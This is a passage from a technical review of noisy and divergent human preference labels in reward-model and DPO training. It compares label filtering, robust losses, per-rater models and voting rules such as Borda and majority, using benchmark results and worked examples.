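Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to avoid this by training two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the labels to which it gives the highest probability, and the other model trains on them. The share of labels kept is 1 minus the estimated noise rate, so this method also requires a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. Training moves from pairs with large margins to pairs with small ones, which is meant to keep the two models at a similar level.

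RIME (2024) filters preference labels for simulated robots. According to *When Human Preferences Flip*, it uses the loss during training to identify clean labels. This works because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels.

Filtering also depends on the loss used to rank the labels. In an experiment with flipped labels, Liang and colleagues examined the 20% of labels with the highest loss. Flipped labels made up 60% of that group under ROPO's loss and about 34% under DPO's. Dropping the whole group would discard many correct labels in either case, but fewer after training with ROPO's more robust loss.

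### How performance falls as noise rises

Flipping a share e of labels multiplies the majority's lead in every vote by 1 − 2e, while the random variation in the labels stays about as large. Detecting the smaller lead therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for rDPO with this factor, for policies that depend linearly on fixed features. The factor is 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%, so the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF would be equivalent to about 58,000 clean ones after 20% flips and 6,400 after 40%. The theory thus predicts that plenty of data can make up for moderate noise, but that the number of labels needed rises steeply beyond about 30% flips.

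Early experiments suggested that trained models are sensitive to flipped preference labels. In 2024 Gao, Alon and Metzler reported that raising the flip rate by 10 percentage points could reduce a trained model's win rate by 30 percentage points. Liang and colleagues found that flipping 20% of labels lowered win rates by up to 14.4% for DPO and 5.0% for IPO, but by at most 2.4% for ROPO.

Win rates can be misleading when comparing robust losses with label correction and filtering. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, a small DPO model was trained on UltraFeedback with some of the labels flipped. When the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, the model's accuracy on held-out preferences fell from 58.6% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing, but its win rate rose from 56.4% to 64.4%.

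The accuracy of separately trained reward models gives a clearer picture. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on three datasets, using the plain logistic loss and uniform flips:

| Training data | Test | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Held-out pairs | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
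| Skywork's preference data | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Flipping the first 20% of training labels lowers accuracy by between 1.6 and 14.4 points, so no single curve describes how reward models respond to noise. On HH-RLHF, errors in the test labels make the drop look smaller than it is. If 18.4% of those labels are wrong, as Song and colleagues estimated using an AI judge, measured differences in accuracy are only about 0.63 times the true ones.

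*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result. A Llama reward model trained on graded HelpSteer2 labels still scored 75.7% on RewardBench when half of the labels had been replaced with random values. With binary labels, the same replacement would flip 25% of them. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, though in theory it needs more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy. Bradley-Terry noise mostly flips labels on pairs with similar rewards, so it does less harm than flipping the same share of labels uniformly at random.

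### Several methods on the same data

The next table lists tests that each compared several methods on the same noisy data. "Accuracy" is how often a separate reward model, or DPO's implied reward, agrees with held-out labels or a benchmark. In the "best of 20" tests, a reward model picks one of 20 responses, and the score is how often GPT-5 prefers that pick to the original model's ordinary answer. "Policy" is the final language model's win rate. All scores are percentages.

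| Paper, model and data | What is tested | Flips | Plain | cDPO | rDPO | Robust loss | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3B, HH-RLHF | Reward model, accuracy | Uniform, 20% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.9 | ROPO 67.5 | Two models 70.4 |
| Same | Same | Uniform, 40% | 60.0 | 59.5 | 56.4 | ROPO 52.8 | Two models 61.1 |
| Same, UltraFeedback | Same | Uniform, 20% | 67.3 | 67.8 | 69.7 | ROPO 70.6 | Two models 71.7 |
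| Same | Same | Uniform, 40% | 62.6 | 62.4 | 64.0 | ROPO 65.3 | Two models 64.1 |
| Same, Skywork's data | Reward model, RewardBench | Uniform, 20% | 69.4 | 74.8 | 73.7 | ROPO 74.1 | Two models 78.8 |
| Same | Same | Uniform, 40% | 60.6 | 61.7 | 57.9 | ROPO 64.0 | Two models 69.4 |
| *When Human Preferences Flip*, Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Implied reward, accuracy | By content, 20% | 73.9 | 75.2 | 74.0 | ROPO 75.8 | FA-DPO 78.8 |
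| Same | Same | By content, 40% | 65.0 | 65.7 | 64.0 | ROPO 66.6 | FA-DPO 78.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3B, HH-RLHF | Reward model, best of 20 | Uniform, 40% | 69.7 | 70.1 | 72.4 | – | URM 72.6 |
| Same, Reddit summaries | Same | Uniform, 40% | 69.1 | 69.9 | 68.6 | – | URM 77.5 |
| Same, HH-RLHF | Policy | Uniform, 40% | 69.8 | 70.9 | 84.4 | Dr. DPO 81.6 | UDPO 85.6 |
| Same, Reddit summaries | Policy | Uniform, 40% | 56.1 | 57.0 | 77.3 | Dr. DPO 82.9 | UDPO 77.2 |
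| Cao and colleagues, Llama 8B, UltraFeedback prompts | Policy, length-adjusted | None added | 40.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 | Hölder-DPO 39.3 | RE-PO 44.1 |

Dr. DPO combines DPO with distributionally robust optimisation, a technique that trains a model for a range of data distributions around the recorded one.

Filtering with two models has the best record in the tests of separately trained reward models. It beat the plain loss in all six rows where it appears, by 1.1 to 9.4 points. ROPO beat the plain loss in five of those rows, by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but was 7.2 points worse in the other. However, the two-model method used an estimate of the noise rate, and it trains twice as many networks.

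The two methods that use a fixed flip rate, cDPO and rDPO, gave less consistent results. cDPO stayed within about a point of the plain loss in most rows. With 40% flips, rDPO did worse than the plain loss in two of Zhang and colleagues' three reward-model tests. At that rate, the constant part of its gradient, of size 2, outweighs the part that depends on the margin. This makes the loss close to the unhinged loss, which did poorly at low noise in Nishimori and colleagues' test.

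The corrections look much stronger in tests of a DPO policy than in tests of a reward model. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, UDPO beat DPO by 15.8 points, but URM, which uses the same loss in a reward model, beat the plain loss by only 2.9. For rDPO the gains were 14.6 and 2.7 points. A likely reason is that choosing the best of 20 responses depends only on the order of their rewards, whereas a DPO policy also depends on the size of the rewards. Uniform flips shrink rewards much more than they disturb the order, and these losses mainly restore the size. Luo and colleagues' simulations showed the same pattern for R3M's penalty. A developer could get part of this benefit more simply by lowering β or scaling up the rewards.

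FA-DPO's results show how much a method can gain when its model of the noise is close to right. The researchers flipped labels artificially, using a logistic model to select pairs by features of their content, including length. FA-DPO also fits a logistic model, but the researchers restricted it to the length features so that it couldn't match the source of the flips exactly. Its accuracy was as high with 40% flips as with 20%. The other methods' accuracy fell by about 10 points, because most labels on the affected pairs were wrong and no loss that relies on the majority label could recover the right order. The test still favours FA-DPO, because length was one of the features used to select the flips.

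Without added label flips, the differences are mostly smaller. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO changed the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' reward models by between −0.7 and +1.3 points, while the two-model method raised it by 4.3 points on HH-RLHF and 1.0 on UltraFeedback. After training on Skywork's data, all three losses lowered RewardBench accuracy by about 2 points. After training on HH-RLHF, they raised RewardBench accuracy by 3 to 7 points, and the two-model method raised it by 11.

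### Limits of these comparisons

Most of the noise in these tests is artificial and uniform. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping the labels of a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs as a standard protocol, which suits cDPO, rDPO and URM because they assume such flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tests flips that favour shorter responses. Its method gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins and does not model the noise. It had higher reward accuracy than dedicated robust methods under both kinds of flips.

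Tuning is also unequal. The paper's own method wins in 11 of the 13 rows above, and methods often do worse when other researchers test them. Hölder-DPO beat DPO by about 5 points in Fujisawa and colleagues' tests with 40% of labels flipped, but scored 1.5 points below DPO with Cao and colleagues' Llama model and no added flips. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for every baseline, but their win rate for IPO on HH-RLHF still rose from 85.6% to 89.3% when they flipped 20% of the labels, which suggests that differences of three or four points can be due to chance.

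Language models judged the comparisons behind all the win rates in the table. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref evaluation with a different AI judge and found similar gains, but two AI judges can be biased toward the same style.

Few studies directly test median or quantile losses on A-or-B labels. Pan and colleagues compare their reward-modelling method with 14 others for noisy labels, none of which uses a median, quantile or Huber loss. Absolute error on the predicted probability is the closest equivalent. As with graded comparisons, the choice of quantile makes no difference if the two responses appear in random order, so testing other quantiles separately would add nothing.

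Nishimori and colleagues trained separate reward models with this loss only on handwritten digits. The nearest evidence for reward models trained on text preferences comes from ROPO's mixed loss. None of the comparisons in the table include the clipped logistic loss, the counterpart of the Huber loss, although R3M's results with DPO provide some indirect evidence about it.

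## Outlier raters who are right: error and disagreement

In experiments with flipped labels, researchers know which labels are wrong because they flipped them. A real rater can disagree with the others because they made a mistake or because they hold a different view. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes, and signal if raters had to draw on their own beliefs and experience. A loss can't distinguish the two, because it depends only on the margin or the residual, which can be the same in both cases.

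### What each loss leaves of a minority view

Suppose 30% of raters consistently prefer a cautious answer and the other 70% prefer a more direct one. The table shows how far the direct answer leads under each loss with unlimited A-or-B labels. The last column shows how often the optimal policy would choose the cautious answer over the direct one, with β = 1 and a reference model that writes both equally often.

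| Loss | Lead of the direct answer | Cautious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 | 30% |
| 10% random answers | 0.96 | 28% |
| Clipped logistic, λ = 0.5 | 1.30 | 21% |
| Clipped logistic, λ = 0.1 | 3.11 | 4% |
| Majority label (median) | ∞ | 0% |
| Absolute error, Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) | ∞ | 0% |

The logistic loss averages the labels, which preserves the minority's exact share. The median removes the minority view entirely, as do two of the redescending losses. The loss that assumes 10% random answers also redescends, but it preserves most of the minority's share, because random answering would give the cautious answer only 5% of all labels. Even under the logistic loss, reinforcement learning can nearly erase the minority view from the model's answers. With β = 0.1, the policy would choose the cautious answer about once in 4,800 times.

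With graded ratings, the loss determines whether a minority with strong views can outweigh the majority. If the 70% rate the direct answer better by 1 and the 30% rate the cautious answer better by 3, the mean is −0.2, so the cautious answer wins. The median is 1 and the Huber value with λ = 1 is 0.57, so the direct answer wins under both. Tukey's biweight with c = 3 also gives 1 if the fit starts near the majority, because the minority then has no influence. The ratings would look the same if the 30% had mixed up the two answers, and the wrong answer would then win under the mean.

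Trained reward models may preserve a split among raters less well than these calculations suggest. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on every rater's label and checked whether reward differences were smaller on pairs that divided the raters. Using these differences to detect divided pairs gave an AUC of 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, no better than guessing. Models that also predict a spread reached 0.58 to 0.65 and predicted which response raters preferred about as accurately.

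### What a second label from the same rater adds

Suppose each rater labels two pairs, each with a cautious and a direct answer. If 30% of raters always prefer the cautious answer and the rest always prefer the direct one, 30% choose the cautious answer twice and nobody switches. If every rater prefers the direct answer but independently mislabels each pair 30% of the time, only 9% choose the cautious answer twice and 42% switch. The pooled labels split 70 to 30 in both cases, so distinguishing disagreement from error requires knowing which labels came from the same rater.

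*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys theoretical results showing that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under suitable assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how preferences are distributed. A rater's decision time can also indicate how strong the preference is.

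Linking labels to the raters who gave them makes it possible to tell systematic differences from random ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, treats systematic differences as something a model can learn and random ones as something it can't. Linked labels don't show whether a systematic difference reflects a considered view, because a rater who misunderstood the instructions can be just as consistent as one who values caution.

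### Models with terms for each rater

The Huber loss is equivalent to least squares with a separate correction for each comparison. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, attach the corrections to raters instead. Their model of one rater's comparison of responses i and j is

y = [s(i) + t(i)] − [s(j) + t(j)] + b + noise.

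Here s is the score shared by all raters, t is a rater's deviation from it, and b is that rater's bias towards the side shown first. A penalty keeps t and b at zero for most raters. Fitting starts from the common ranking and gradually gives more raters their own terms, beginning with those who deviate a lot and have made many comparisons. Because a rater's terms also affect that rater's held-out labels, cross-validation can determine when to stop, which it couldn't do for Huber-LASSO.

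The table's errors on held-out comparisons appear to be mean squared errors. If so, the noise alone would contribute 0.09 in the simulation.

| Data | Raters | Common ranking only | With rater terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Which face is older | 94 | 0.572 | 0.446 |
| Image quality (one of 15 image sets) | 342 in all sets | 0.514 | 0.324 |
| Which college is more attractive | 340 | 0.822 | 0.720 |

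The relative gain was smallest for colleges, where raters made 26 comparisons each on average. Seven of the 340 raters received their own ranking. HelpSteer3-Preference has about as few ratings per rater, so this method would probably find few distinct views in that dataset.

In the face data, the common ranking had a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old, while an outlier rater, whose ranking differed greatly from the common one, had them in the correct order. This is weak evidence that the rater was perceptive, since someone who reversed every answer would also have got that pair right. But it shows that distance from the majority is a poor measure of error.

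Many of the other outliers were clicking without judging the images. In the image-quality data, seven of the ten raters with the strongest side bias chose the left image every time, one of them 96 times in a row. The researchers traced this to a website default that selected the left button. Nine of the ten raters with the most distinctive personal rankings under the model were also such raters. Their choices did not depend on quality, so their estimated scores were close to zero for every image, which is far from the common ranking. A large personal deviation can therefore mean that a rater has no view, so analysts have to check it against the rater's side bias.

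*From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to rewards based on features and to Bradley-Terry probabilities. It compared the model with methods that fit one common score, including HodgeRank and URLR, a robust ranking method. In a simulation where raters had different preferences, HodgeRank mispredicted 31.0% of individual choices, URLR 32.0%, and the Bradley-Terry version with rater terms 18.0%. On film ratings, the figures were 43.6%, 44.1% and 32.8%. The test favours rater terms because it scores predictions of individual choices. Still, URLR did no better than HodgeRank, as one would expect if most apparent outliers were differences in taste.

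Even when a reward model uses data on who gave each label, it treats disagreement as error if raters can differ only in reliability. A common approach, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives each rater one rationality parameter, which scales the difference in rewards. A rater with a low value is modelled as answering almost at random, and no positive value can represent someone who usually prefers the response with the lower reward.

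RE-PO, which estimates the probability that each rater's label is correct, can go further and count dissenters' votes as votes for the answer they rejected. Suppose the cautious 30% of raters label only pairs on which the model gives their choice a probability of 30%. If their estimated reliability starts at 0.9, successive full updates lower it to 0.79, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.23. As the estimate approaches zero, the method reverses their labels into votes for the direct answer. The estimate would stay higher if these raters agreed with the majority on most other questions.

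Some apparent outliers only use the rating scale differently. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and predicts each rater's score as a slope times the reward, plus an offset. Slopes and offsets estimated from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average, giving more weight to more precise estimates. If the slope varies between raters with variance 4 and one rater's estimate has a sampling variance of 12, that estimate gets a weight of 4/(4 + 12), or a quarter, and the population average gets the rest.

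This correction cut the typical error in predicting held-out scores for 1,394 raters in PRISM from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, or by 8.6%. For harm ratings in PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.7%. Part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the rewards, so that part comes from knowing who tends to score high or low. Of six characteristics such as age, education and politics, only gender had a clear relation to the offset, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation, so demographic groups can't replace rater identities. As long as the slope is positive, the correction doesn't change which response a rater is predicted to prefer, so it can recognise a harsh rater but not one with different priorities.

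### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions can show whether a rater has a stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference, as with the reply to "Hello", and 14 to preferences that raters constructed on the spot. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could be seen as balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common each type is overall.

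When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters tended to see more harm, but they weren't necessarily more accurate. The difference could be because careless answers tend towards the middle of a scale, which would lower the average on harmful prompts, but a rater who gives every prompt 100 also passes any consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model, and note that consistency checks can't detect raters who interpret a criterion differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive instead of informative.

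A strict filter also discards weak preferences. After its repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only pairs on which raters had called one response "much better", leaving 291 of 821 judgements. Someone who chooses A three times out of four has a real but mild preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable.

Reading behaviour may be another clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was associated with agreement between annotators, and longer, looping reading paths with disagreement.

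### Why raters of preference data disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. They counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed on the better response and at least one had more than a slight preference, which was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of causes from 100 divided pairs per dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more from each, allowing several causes per pair.

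| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that individual preferences explain most of the disagreement and that over 75% of it involves factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. However, the study doesn't measure how often raters make mistakes. Its "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, and no category covers careless rating. The researchers inferred causes from the texts without asking the raters, so if someone clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short response, they would probably count the disagreement as a difference in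 taste over length.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups who labelled MultiPref, ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts, with two raters from each group per pair. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where both were internally unanimous. Either a real difference between the groups or random rating errors could produce this rate. If every pair had a right answer and each rater independently erred 18% of the time, two unanimous groups would still contradict each other on about 9% of such pairs.

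Both groups' labels ranked the six language models in the same order, so a stable leaderboard can hide disagreement over individual pairs. Reward models learn from those pairs, but Jha didn't test whether training on one group's labels rather than the other's produces a different model. Jha couldn't make the comparison on two other datasets because one had no item rated by more than one person and the other didn't record who gave each rating. Jha therefore recommends that developers keep every rater's label.

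Asking raters why they disagreed is a more direct way to find errors. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They gave error as the reason in 2% to 21% of cases, depending on the question. They often decided both answers were correct, and most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment. No comparable review exists for the large preference datasets, so it is unknown how much of their disagreement is error. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels are subjective but still count more than a third of HH-RLHF as noise.

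### Borda counting and majority rule

In social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences, choosing a loss amounts to choosing a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model follows the Borda rule when every response can have its own reward and comparisons are unlimited. This rule ranks each response A by its Borda score, which is the share of raters who prefer A to another response B, averaged over the responses B that A might face. At the optimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero, so the average of σ(r(A) − r(B)) over the same responses B must equal A's Borda score. That average rises with r(A), so ranking by reward is the same as ranking by Borda score.

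Taking the majority label for each pair first leads to a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The two rules can disagree about the best response. Suppose there are four possible answers, and the cautious 30% like a warning but dislike the plain direct answer most of all:

| Answer | Rank for 70% | Rank for 30% | Borda score | Bradley-Terry reward | Majority contests won |
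|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 4 | 70% | 1.0 | 3 |
| Direct with a warning | 2 | 1 | 77% | 1.3 | 2 |
| Hedged | 3 | 2 | 43% | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 4 | 3 | 10% | −1.5 | 0 |

In a direct comparison, 70% of raters prefer the plain answer to the one with a warning. Bradley-Terry fitting nevertheless ranks the answer with the warning first, while majority labels and absolute error both rank the plain answer first.

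The case for Borda is that it favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable and gives a low rank to those that a substantial group strongly dislikes. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. Borda rankings also depend on which other answers are in the data. Without the refusal in this example, the plain answer would win by 70% to 65%. Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies of one answer can change Bradley-Terry rewards for the same reason, which is a practical concern when a language model generates the candidates.

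Under majority rule, an answer that beats every other in direct comparison wins, whatever else is in the data. Raters also have less reason to exaggerate. But 51% of raters can decide every question, however strongly the rest object. Majorities can also form cycles, and Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that these cycles become more visible as a reward model distinguishes responses more finely.

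The difference matters less when a prompt has only two responses, because the Borda winner is then also the majority winner. The logistic loss still depends on how close the vote was, which affects what the model learns about similar prompts.

A third position is that no single score should settle such disagreements. A developer can predict the spread of opinion, fit terms for each rater, or train a policy directly on pairwise votes. Halpern and colleagues describe one method of the last kind, Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no other would beat in a majority comparison. It mixes several answers when majorities form a cycle. But if one answer beats all the others, it always gives that answer, so in this example its output would not reflect the minority's view at all.

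### The case for limiting outliers anyway

Defenders of robust losses can reply that the mean also leaves minorities exposed, in this case to hostile raters. Suppose ten accounts rate a pair of answers on a topic that matters mainly to a small community. Seven belong to members, who rate the accurate answer 1, and three hostile accounts rate it −3. The mean is −0.2 and the median is 1, the same as when 30% of raters sincerely and strongly preferred caution, but here the median protects the community by favouring the accurate answer. Small groups are especially vulnerable to such attacks because few honest people rate the topics they care about.

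This argument is strongest for graded ratings. With A-or-B labels on a single pair, attackers need half the votes to reverse the order under the logistic loss, just as they do under majority rule. They can gain more influence by submitting many labels or by choosing pairs with extreme features. A robust loss limits the pull of each label, but one account can still submit a thousand of them. The regularised median addresses this by limiting each rater's total influence, and it applies the same limit to sincere dissenters as to everyone else.

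There is little evidence on how common hostile raters are. In the face data, one rater largely reversed the common ranking, and Xu and colleagues recommend removing that rater as an adversary. The rater may instead have misunderstood the question and picked the younger face. In PRISM, Raj found only one rater in 1,394 whose predicted scores fell as the shared reward rose, though pulling the estimates towards the average could have hidden others. Raters who always click one side are better documented. If the order of responses is random, a developer can find them by counting left and right choices, without reducing the weight of anyone's dissenting labels.
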